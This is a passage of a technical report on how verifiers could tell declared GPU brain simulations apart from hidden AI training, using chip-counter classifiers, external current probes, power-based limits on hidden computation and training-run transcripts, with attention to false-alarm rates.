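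A random forest uses the features to estimate the probability that a window comes from AI training. It consists of 400 decision trees, each built from a random sample of labelled windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a new window, such as whether mean power exceeds some value, until the window reaches an end point. The tree then estimates the probability from the labelled windows that reached the same end point. The forest averages the 400 estimates, and the verifier sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

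The version meant for deployment uses two forests. The first uses every feature to decide whether a job is machine learning. If it is, the second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest's inputs so that it would not depend on the typical levels of particular chips or models.

### How accurate it was

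The data came from 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in all, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352 and non-AI work for 185. The classifier's accuracy depended on how much of a test was absent from its training data.

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
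| The program (undisguised) | 97.6% on average |
| The GPU model | 100% on eight models, 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |
| The disguise, in the hardest cases | 43–87% of training detected |

At 98.2% accuracy, the classifier caught 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly called 3.06% of other windows training (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for undisguised jobs, but the calculation covers 1,396 runs, so it must include most of the 421 disguised ones. Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

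For brain simulation, the 97.6% is more informative, because a simulator would be new to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari got this figure by leaving out one program at a time, training the classifier on the others and testing it on the missing one. But the figure is an average over about 90 programs, so the classifier could have been slightly unreliable on many of them, or right about nearly all and completely wrong about two.

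A classifier trained on eight GPU models worked almost perfectly on the ninth, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about the B200. Training on only one GPU model was less reliable, and classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a good range of chips, but not from every model it inspects.

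Rahman and Tajdari also tested training disguised as other work, over five rounds of devising new disguises and then retraining the classifier. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The 43 to 87% detection rate applies to unfamiliar disguises designed by someone with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. Any training run large enough to matter under the draft treaty would use many GPUs, but these tests used at most eight, all in one machine.

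They argue that detection should hold up because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and an evader cannot remove the extra work without also removing the learning. The argument doesn't apply to a job declared as a brain simulation. A simulation has no tokens, and its energy use depends on the neuron model, the firing rate and the quality of the code, so the verifier has no obvious baseline for spotting extra computation.

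### The jobs that were not AI

The 185 non-AI runs consist of 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle GPUs and 14 described only as miscellaneous. The scientific examples are Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, and n-body physics, which tracks many objects that attract one another. Rahman and Tajdari count 19 distinct non-AI programs in one place and 16 in another.

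The paper names no neural simulation. The appendix catalogue lists only disguised training. One of the 14 miscellaneous runs could be a brain model, but nothing in the paper suggests it.

Rahman and Tajdari cite the MIT work as earlier evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing, but every labelled job in that dataset was a neural network. Their own false-positive rate combines inference with non-AI work, and about two-thirds of those runs are inference. If every run contributed a similar number of windows, the rate for non-AI jobs alone could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

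Later experiments have used sensors outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) included 25 non-AI workloads, but its abstract does not list them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an H200.

### Where a spiking simulation would probably fall

What follows is inference from the classifier's features and from the way simulators work, not a measurement.

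A simulator sets up its network and then repeats the same step until the run ends. For example, the main program for a GeNN simulation, printed in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018), allocates memory, initialises the network and then advances the model one step at a time in a loop. Memory use should therefore rise at the start and then stay flat, unless the program keeps a growing record of spikes on the chip.

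How memory use rises at the start of a job depends on the software. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023), NEST GPU took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds to build a network directly in the GPU's memory. An older method, which builds the network in the computer's main memory and then copies it to the GPU, took 45 to 61 seconds. The classifier's features include the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time memory use takes to level off, so the same brain model could produce quite different feature values under the two methods.

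After that, the readings should be steady. Nvidia counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it, so the processor reading would be close to 100% even if the arithmetic units spent nearly all their time waiting for data. Power would probably be moderate, like the 260 watts implied for the microcircuit on a 450-watt card. The simulation's steps are far too short to show up in a counter read once a second.

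N-body physics is probably the closest match to brain simulation in the collection, since both update many interacting objects in small time steps. The microcircuit needs only about 2 gigabytes of memory at seven bytes per synapse. A simulation of that size on one chip would probably be classified as non-AI work.

A simulation that fills an H100's 80 gigabytes is harder to classify. Peak memory use is one of the main signals for deciding whether a job is machine learning, and the jobs in the collection that fill a large chip are probably mostly AI models. If the first forest misclassified the simulation as machine learning, the second would have to label it training or inference. A steady load would favour training because, as Heim and colleagues note, training tends to keep a chip's cores constantly busy, while inference load rises and falls with demand. The lack of a training rhythm would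 favour inference. On balance, a large simulation has a fair chance of raising a false alarm.

A slow simulation's power draw might also rise and fall regularly, because networks of neurons often fire in waves and delivering more spikes takes more energy. If a model runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time, as the Fudan simulation did, a brain wave that repeats ten times per biological second will recur every 6.5 to 12 seconds on the chip. That is slow enough for the classifier to detect, but a large training run's power draw can have a similar period. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the change in power would be large enough to matter.

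The classifier also has no category for unfamiliar work. Every window reaches an end point in every tree, even if it barely resembles the labelled examples there, so the forest can assign a label with high confidence to a kind of program that was not in its training data.

### Counters that would separate them better

The nine counters barely capture two of the largest physical differences between simulation and training. None of them measures tensor-core activity, although Rahman and Tajdari's appendix mentions it among the signals that separate AI from other work. PCIe readings also don't include any gradients that chips in the same server exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's faster direct connection.

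Rahman and Tajdari judged that arithmetic intensity alone was not enough to identify training. On an H100, 101 of their 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. But all 286 were AI models doing inference or similar forward-only work. An ordinary spiking simulation would fall far below that range, so arithmetic intensity could still separate simulation from training very well.

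Nvidia's monitoring software can report the necessary counters. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a Harvard University dashboard that uses them to sort jobs by fixed rules. A job counts as "tensor compute" if the tensor cores are active at least 15% of the time and the chip's processors at least 40%. An ordinary spiking simulation should fail that test by a wide margin.

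The dashboard could still give a simulation any of several labels. It would be "memory-bound" if memory were active at least half the time and the processors less than half. But a processor counts as active whenever it has work assigned, even while it waits for data, so the same simulation might be labeled "compute-heavy". It would probably not get the scientific-computing label, which requires the 64-bit units to be active at least 20% of the time. If the simulation performs 0.2 operations per byte, an H100's memory can supply only enough data to keep those units about 2% busy. These rules could show that a job doesn't look like efficient training, but they couldn't confirm that it was a brain simulation.

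A more direct test would check whether the program changes its parameters, which a simulation with fixed synapses never does. Heim and colleagues list changes to the weights in memory as one signal a cloud company might use, but say these changes cannot currently be observed.

### How many alarms would be correct

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms. It depends on how common training is among the jobs it checks. If a fraction $p$ of jobs are training, the share of alarms that are correct is

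$$\frac{0.989\,p}{0.989\,p + 0.0306\,(1-p)}$$

If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training, the classifier catches 9.9 of them on average. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 990, or 30.3 jobs, so only about a quarter of its roughly 40 alarms are correct.

| Training jobs per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536 | 530 | 14 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
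| 10 | 9.9 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The top row matches Rahman and Tajdari's test, in which 97.4% of alarms were correct. Given their error rates, about 54% of the test windows must have come from training. Training should make up a far smaller share of the work on a cluster declared for brain simulation. If the operator is honest, the cluster does no training, so every alarm is false.

Training is common in some computing centres. In *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 618 machine-learning jobs and 4,522 other jobs per day on Lisa, a Dutch national cluster. If every machine-learning job were training and every other job also ran on a GPU, about 82% of alarms would be correct. But most of the other jobs ran on ordinary processors, and half lasted no more than 24 seconds, too short to fill a 30-second window.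 A verifier at such a centre would also know about most of the training from declarations, so it would be looking for undeclared training, which should be much rarer.

The published error rates are for 30-second windows, but the example treats each job as one decision. A ten-hour simulation produces about 2,400 overlapping windows, and at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, about 73 of them would be wrongly classified as training. The verifier would have to combine the results, for instance by acting only if most windows were classified as training. That works well if the errors are random, but it doesn't help if the classifier consistently misclassifies a particular program, because all 2,400 windows could then be wrong.

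A separate kind of evidence would help more. One alarm multiplies the odds of training by about 32 (recall of 0.989 divided by a false-positive rate of 0.0306). In the 10-in-1,000 example, a second alarm from an equally accurate but independent test would raise the probability from 25% to 91%. The classifier alone could reach 90% at the same recall only if its false-positive rate fell to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the published figure. For now, an alarm would justify asking for more evidence but not halting a simulation.

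### When the verifier cannot trust the counters

These figures hold only if the operator has not altered the readings. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for Rahman's follow-up project, acknowledges that an evader could insert false readings. Tamper-proof counters and external sensors are two possible remedies.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores another approach, for cases in which the verifier trusts neither the computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If another program is using the part of the chip that the puzzle needs, the answer arrives late.

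They built three puzzles that load the chip in different ways. The first runs a search that uses a lot of memory and parallel computing power, like cryptocurrency mining. The second runs a chain of calculations that must be done in order on the chip's ordinary cores. The third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores. In tests on T4 and H100 chips, running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more.

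Comparing how much each puzzle slows down could, in principle, help separate simulation from training. A spiking simulation should slow the ordinary-core puzzle more than the matrix puzzle, while training should slow the matrix puzzle a lot. This is also an extrapolation, since Monfared and colleagues tested only language-model inference. It assumes that the chip runs the puzzle and the other program at the same time. If they take turns, any busy program will slow every puzzle.

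The fourth probe tests memory. The verifier stores a large block of random data on the GPU and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that needs all of it. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the operator had moved the data to the computer's main memory. The test uses little power and hardly slows a language model that fits in the remaining space, but it would seriously hinder brain simulation, which needs that memory. A mouse emulation that otherwise fits on 13 to 25 H100s would need 50 to 100 if each chip had only 20 gigabytes free.

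Monfared and colleagues did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates for any of the probes, so they cannot yet replace the counter-based classifier.

### The missing test

The obvious experiment is to run brain simulations on the chips that Rahman and Tajdari used and feed the readings to their released classifier. The cortical microcircuit is a good starting point because several GPU simulators already run it. Schöfmann and colleagues logged power every 0.1 seconds while simulating it on Graphcore chips, and Senk and colleagues measured power at the wall socket for NEST GPU. Both teams were studying the simulation's energy use, not whether it looked like training.

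The experiment should include several simulators, simple and detailed neurons, and networks that fill anywhere from a few gigabytes to a chip's whole memory. It should also include the dense-matrix version that keeps tensor cores busy, and simulations spread over several servers. Runs need to last long enough to produce many windows. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated 15 minutes of biological time, but at their top speed that took only 40 seconds.

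The researchers would first test whether the released classifier mistakes simulations for AI training. They would then add some simulations to its training data and test it on a simulator it had not seen, because leaving out only individual runs would show merely that it can recognise familiar software. They should also check that it still detects AI training, including training declared as simulation, because teaching it to accept steady jobs that use a lot of memory might make it miss some AI training jobs.

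The classifier should be tested on the nine counters with and without readings of tensor-core activity, memory traffic and number format, to show how much they help. Results for each simulator would be more useful than one average, which could hide a simulator that the classifier always gets wrong.

If 300 independent runs produced no false alarms, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Showing that it was below the 0.11% needed in the base-rate example would take about 2,700 such runs. Repeated runs of the same program are not really independent, so the variety of programs matters more than the total number of runs. A first version with 300 ten-minute runs on single chips would take only 50 GPU-hours, less than half of what Rahman and Tajdari used.

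## Measuring electrical current and power from outside

Readings from a chip's own counters reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator could invent the readings, or record them during an approved job and replay them while a different job runs. No classifier can correct for that. A sensor on the chip's power cable is harder to fool, because software can change its reading only by changing how much current the chip draws. But someone has to fit the sensors, protect them from tampering and probably keep inspectors on site.

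### How a current probe works

Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop of finely wound wire that clips around a power cable. Current in the cable produces a magnetic field. When the current $I$ changes, so does the field, and the changing field induces a voltage $v$ in the coil:

$$v(t) = M\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

$M$ is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover changes in the current, and output 50 millivolts per ampere. On a 12-volt supply, a sudden 120-watt rise in power is a 10-ampere rise in current, which changes the probe's output by half a volt.

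A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the probe cannot measure a chip's average power. It responds to fluctuations from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz. Slower changes in the chip's activity show up indirectly, because they change the size of the faster fluctuations. The probe supplies one signal, which Gargiulo and Kulp sampled ten million times a second, whereas the counters in the previous section supplied nine different readings, each once a second.

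### Recognising training by its current

Gargiulo and Kulp put the probe on one H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. They also ran 25 non-AI workloads ten times each.

The classifier uses two random forests, like the classifier that reads chip counters. It correctly labelled 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work, even though it had not seen the language models it was tested on. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Cutting the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples a second lowered accuracy only to about 95%, because AI workloads produce most of their fluctuations below 20,000 cycles per second.

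The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current during the optimizer update. The tensor cores draw a heavy current during the forward and backward passes, but the optimizer does little arithmetic and mostly waits for memory, which produces a dip that inference does not have. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried disguising training as inference. The classifier still detected most of it, though less reliably when the disguise was unfamiliar, and every disguise slowed the training.

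None of the 25 non-AI workloads was a brain simulation, but several used operations found in one. Sparse-matrix multiplication resembles spike delivery, because it skips zeros in the matrix as spike delivery skips pairs of neurons with no connection. Another workload wrote to random places in memory, as a simulator does when it adds spikes to its input buffers. A third had many parts of the chip update the same memory locations at once, which happens when several spikes reach one neuron together. Others did element-by-element arithmetic, like that of a neuron update, and random-number generation, which many simulators use for background input.

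Gargiulo and Kulp ran each type of operation alone in a loop, but a simulator alternates between them at every time step. Knight and Nowotny describe how GeNN runs one GPU program to update the neurons and another to deliver the spikes. This alternation could make the current rise and fall once per step. The cortical microcircuit takes about 27 microseconds per step on a fast graphics card, so its current would cycle about 37,000 times a second, well above the frequency of most AI activity. The macaque model takes about 1.5 milliseconds per step, so its current would cycle about 670 times a second, which is within the range of AI work.

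Such a rhythm would be positive evidence that a chip is running a simulation, which the counter-based classifier cannot provide. But the power circuits on the card might smooth the rhythm out before a probe could detect it. A probe that samples 38,000 times a second is nearly fast enough for AI but would be too slow to record the microcircuit's rhythm properly.

Neuroscientists have measured the power of spiking simulations for years, but for energy studies, which mostly need averages. In *The brain on low power architectures*, Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues (2018) metered a server at its mains cable and found that it drew 253 watts while simulating 10,000 neurons. About three-quarters of that was baseline power, so metering a whole server may reveal little about the simulation. In *neuroAIx-Framework*, boards of reprogrammable chips running the microcircuit drew an average of 26.5 watts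 each, measured with a current clamp.

Another measurement suggests that average power can hide a large change in the computation. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* measured the current in a cable supplying only the processor while the processor simulated a small network. Adding random input to the neurons made each round of the simulation take 4.3 milliseconds instead of 1.2, but raised the processor's power only from about 24 to 25 watts. The timing of the fluctuations would have shown the change much more clearly than the average did.

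### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

A verifier can also check whether the chip is doing what the operator declared, without needing to know what training looks like. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed such a signature check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code and record readings from the chips as they ran approved jobs. They would look at the code again only if later readings no longer stayed close to the recorded ones.

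*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, by Tom Kimpson, reports the first test of this idea with a current probe. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200. The declared work was idling and two stages of inference, reading prompts and writing answers. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on this work, using 25 features of each five-second window. An isolation forest repeatedly splits its data at random points. A few splits are usually enough to separate an unusual window from the rest, and windows that take fewer splits get higher scores. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the declared windows in a second set of recordings scored above it.

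The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including disguised training, although it had been given no examples of either. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when it flags three of five successive windows. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The check depends on a reliable reference recording, so inspectors must be sure that the chip runs only declared work while they make the recording.

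An alarm means that the work is undeclared, whether or not it is AI training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update. This is an advantage for brain simulation, because inspectors would record the particular simulation that the operator wants to run and would not need to teach the monitor what simulations look like in general. However, Kimpson's declared work came from a single small language model with 168 million weights, and a brain simulation could be far more varied.

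### An emulation that sleeps and wakes

The activity of a simulated brain can change greatly while the program stays the same. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation* (Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues, 2019) simulates a sheet of cortex in two states. In the sleep-like state, waves of activity cross the sheet about three times per simulated second, so at any moment a few regions fire intensely and the rest are nearly silent. In the awake-like state, all the regions fire irregularly at a lower rate. With 720,000 neurons on a small cluster, the simulation ran about 12 times slower than real time in the sleep-like state and 23 times slower in the awake-like state.

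These were ordinary processors, and the team did not measure current, but the timings suggest what a probe might pick up. The processors exchanged spikes once per simulated millisecond, and each cycle took about 12 milliseconds of real time before the model switched to its waking state and 23 afterward. Any rhythm in the current would therefore drop from about 83 cycles per second to about 43. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of AI work differ most clearly below 200 cycles per second, so a change of this size in that range should be easy to detect.

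The alarm would probably go off if the inspectors had recorded only one of the states. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the reference, the check flagged every window of prompt-reading. When the reference contained only answer-writing, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

A seizure-like state would be more extreme because large groups of neurons fire together, so the program would have many more spikes to deliver in some steps than in others. Each burst would lengthen the step and increase memory traffic. An epilepsy researcher might run the simulation specifically to study these bursts.

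The reference for an emulation would therefore have to cover the start of the run, every state that the operator expects and the transitions between them. Golosio and colleagues simulated half a second of the macaque model to let its activity settle before taking measurements. Depending on the strength of its synapses, the same model can be quiet or have higher firing rates and more interaction between brain areas. Loading the model and collecting results also affect the power draw. In *Comparing Neuromorphic Solutions in Action*, the workstation attached to the GPU used considerable power for such tasks.

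A recording from one chip might not be valid for another. The macaque model runs each brain area on its own GPU, and the areas differ in size and activity. In a sleep-like state, a wave of activity would also reach the chips at different times. Inspectors might need a recording from every chip, and a new one whenever the operator moved a brain area to different hardware.

Making these recordings could take a long time. A human sleep cycle lasts about 90 minutes, which would take four to seven days to simulate at the speed of the Fudan simulation. Kimpson also recommends spreading the recording over several sessions, after finding that a reference made from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

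A researcher could shorten the job by deliberately putting the model into each state, as Pastorelli and colleagues did by choosing the synapse strengths. That works for known states, but much of the point of an emulation is to see what it does under new conditions. Inspectors cannot record a state that nobody has seen yet, so the operator would have to accept an alarm whenever the simulation did something new.

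A reference broad enough to cover simulated sleep, waking, seizures and everything in between might also cause the check to accept some training. In Kimpson's test, the declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the ranges already overlapped slightly for one language model. Inspectors could run known training on the same chip from time to time to check that the monitor still raised an alarm.

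A simulation whose synapses change would be even harder to tell from training. Pastorelli and colleagues switched learning off for their tests, but their simulator can adjust all the synapses once per simulated second. Such a regular pass through memory might look rather like an optimizer update.

### Alarms from 1,000 GPUs

If Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip in a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the monitor would raise about 114 alarms an hour. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, 19 inspectors would have to be working at all times. For the whole cluster to average one false alarm a day, the rate per chip would have to be about 2,700 times lower.

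The rate may not carry over, however. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single alarm came during that time. The monitor was tested on answer-writing for less than half an hour and raised no alarm, so Kimpson could only put the true rate below 6.3 an hour. At that limit, 1,000 GPUs could still produce nearly 6,300 alarms an hour. Results from idling and answer-writing are also weak evidence of how often a brain simulation would trigger the monitor.

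A training run large enough to matter would use many chips at once, so the verifier could ignore alarms from only a few chips. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and the chips raised them independently, then at Kimpson's rate an average of only 0.3 chips out of 1,000 would be in alarm at any moment. Ignoring fewer than ten simultaneous alarms would therefore remove practically all of the false ones. But the chips in a cluster are not independent. If a simulated brain fell asleep, hundreds of them could depart from their recordings together, and the rule would not remove those false alarms.

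Combining the signature check with a classifier looks more promising for that case. In Kimpson's tests, a classifier trained on examples from the same chip raised no alarms on the non-AI work that set off the signature check almost constantly. If the signature check detected a change but the classifier found no sign of training, inspectors could give the case a lower priority. Both would rely on the same current signal, though, so they might make some of the same mistakes.

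### Watching the whole building

A verifier might prefer one meter on a data centre's power supply to thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this approach on simulated power readings. When many chips train a model together, they start and finish each step at about the same time, so the building's power use rises and falls with each step. Step length drifts, which blurs the pattern in a long recording, so their method tracks the drift by finding the most likely sequence of step lengths.

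With two readings a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the declared work was inference. Disguised training was harder to detect from five minutes of readings than from a whole day's, and the most effective disguise made training much more expensive.

Slow brain waves could confuse both this method and the counter-based classifier. At the speed Pastorelli and colleagues reported, the sleep-like waves in their model would pass about every four seconds, and the timing of brain waves drifts much like the timing of training steps. Nobody has tested the method on a simulated brain.

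### How much computation a power reading can bound

Power measurements can also put an upper limit on how much computation took place, whatever its kind, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an A100, the H100's predecessor. An 8-bit operation on zeros used 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 32-bit operation on numbers that take more energy to process used 19.5. The same power reading can therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

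They assume that the declared work really ran and that the verifier knows its number format. Even so, the verifier has to allow for the declared work having been expensive when it may have been cheap. The difference could pay for hidden operations. So could the uncertainty about overheads, such as the power that a chip uses while idle. The limit on hidden computation is

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{\Delta P}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,F},\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

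Here $\beta$ is the most hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The declared work uses a share $h$ of that capacity and between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ of energy per operation. A hidden operation uses at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$ of energy, the uncertainty in overhead power is $\Delta P$, and the chip's peak speed is $F$. The second expression in the brackets is the capacity left for hidden work. It includes a factor $\gamma$ because hidden work in a shorter number format can run faster.

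On an A100, declared 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. Hidden 8-bit operations use at least 0.51 picojoules each and run twice as fast. The peak 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations a second, and the overhead uncertainty is 41.2 watts. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip. As multiples of the peak 16-bit speed, the energy limit on hidden work is then $0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16$, and the limit set by the chip's spare capacity is $0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$.

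A power meter alone could therefore miss more 8-bit operations than the chip could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. This is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes that an operator can achieve the most favourable value of every factor at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of the chip's capacity.

The limit falls quickly if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 shares to 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, which is only a rough guide.

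| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work | On 1,000 H100s in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared format | 1.16 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations |
| The energy it needed, from running it again | 0.34 | $8.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two language-model blocks they measured | 0.071 | $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| The chip was loaded throughout, so its overhead is less uncertain | 0.059 | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ |

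The second row is hard to reach in practice because the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed, and verifiers don't yet have a trusted way to read either. Without those readings, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what an operator would want to hide. Even the last row allows 15 times the $10^{22}$ operations at which the draft treaty would require inspection.

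### The spare capacity of a simulation

The tensor cores that a spiking simulation leaves idle add up to a lot of spare arithmetic on 1,000 H100s. If they ran at 40% of their peak for 30 days, they would do

$$1{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 2.59 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is the draft treaty's threshold for a banned training run.

The simulation would interfere with training less than one might expect, because training needs arithmetic capacity most, and the simulation leaves much of it spare. Multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows moves so few bytes per operation that running at 40% of an H100's peak arithmetic rate would use only about 9% of its memory bandwidth. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,100 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimizer averages, or 1.4% of the memory on 1,000 H100s. Training also needs memory for intermediate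 results, and the two programs would compete for other parts of the chip, so the simulation would probably slow down.

A simulation does so little arithmetic that $h$ is close to zero, but the formula's first term is still not negligible, because each operation can use so much energy. At the energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for declared work on matrix multiplication, the first term would nearly vanish, leaving the overhead term, which is 0.26 on the first row's assumptions. However, they expect energy per operation to vary much more for memory-limited programs. The microcircuit simulation on a graphics card drew about 260 watts for some 37 billion operations a second. That is about 7,000 picojoules per operation, thousands of times the energy of a matrix operation on the A100.

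It is simpler to ask how closely the verifier can predict the simulation's power. The cheapest hidden 16-bit operation on the A100 cost about 0.76 picojoules, so every unexplained watt could pay for 1.3 trillion operations a second. For 1,000 H100s at that cost, leaving overhead aside:

| Hidden work in 30 days | Extra power per chip | Share of a 260-watt simulation |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | about 300 watts | 116% |
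| $10^{23}$ FLOP | about 30 watts | 12% |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | about 3 watts | 1% |

These figures could be off in either direction. An H100 probably uses less energy per operation than an A100, which would make hidden work harder to see. But the 0.76 picojoule figure is for multiplying zeros, and real training would use more energy.

Either way, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP should be easy to detect, since it would roughly double the simulation's power draw. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP could easily go undetected. Kimpson and colleagues allow for a 5% error in the power reading alone, and random input to the small network described earlier changed the processor's power by about 4%. The fluctuations would be more likely than the total energy to reveal the smaller run. If the operator ran it at 40% of peak, power would jump for about seven hours. If the operator spread it over the month, the optimizer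 updates might still cause dips in the current.

All of these limits depend on the operator having run the whole simulation. An operator who ran only half of it could use the saved energy for training, and the meter reading would be the same.

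## Proving what was computed with records and re-runs

To check that the operator ran all of a declared simulation, the verifier can require records of the run and repeat parts of it. Researchers have worked out much of this method for AI training, where it is used to check whether the declared code and data produced a given set of weights. Verifying a brain simulation requires a different proof, but many of the same techniques can be used.

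### Shavit's design for training runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips keep evidence of what they have trained. Each chip in a training cluster holds some of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in control software pauses the job, copies those weights to the operator's storage and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The chip stores the hash where the operator cannot alter it, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

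The operator keeps a transcript of the run containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier later picks some chips at random, inspects them for tampering and collects the weight hashes stored on them. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. The verifier repeats parts of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, then uses it to see how much computation the run took and whether the run broke any rules.

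Large runs are easier to catch because they take up more chip time. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Shavit calculates that this takes 243 chip inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3's ($3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP), but only 29 for one the size of PaLM's ($2.56 \times 10^{24}$).

This design does not settle how to treat chips that run brain simulations. Shavit points out that AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network and should be saving snapshots. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt. If declaring a brain simulation were enough for an exemption, the chips that the verifier is unsure about would stop saving snapshots.

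### Checking a transcript

The idea of repeating parts of the training comes from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and tests whether each result is close to the later checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences even when they repeat the same calculation.

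Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this for regulators, who face a more capable cheat. Someone who falsely claims a model wants to spend less than the original training cost. An operator hiding a forbidden run has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more. Their scheme, proof-of-training-data, measures the mismatch relative to how far the training moved the weights:

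$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are neighbouring checkpoints, $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the re-run, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the training moved the weights a distance of 10 and the re-run ended 0.1 away from the declared checkpoint, the error would be about 1%.

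Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation for the segments that the verifier doesn't repeat. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training goes on. The verifier can look for the effect in each checkpoint, using a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. The operator also has to commit to a random seed in advance, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The whole procedure can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation. Researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks, and the later schemes are not provably secure either.

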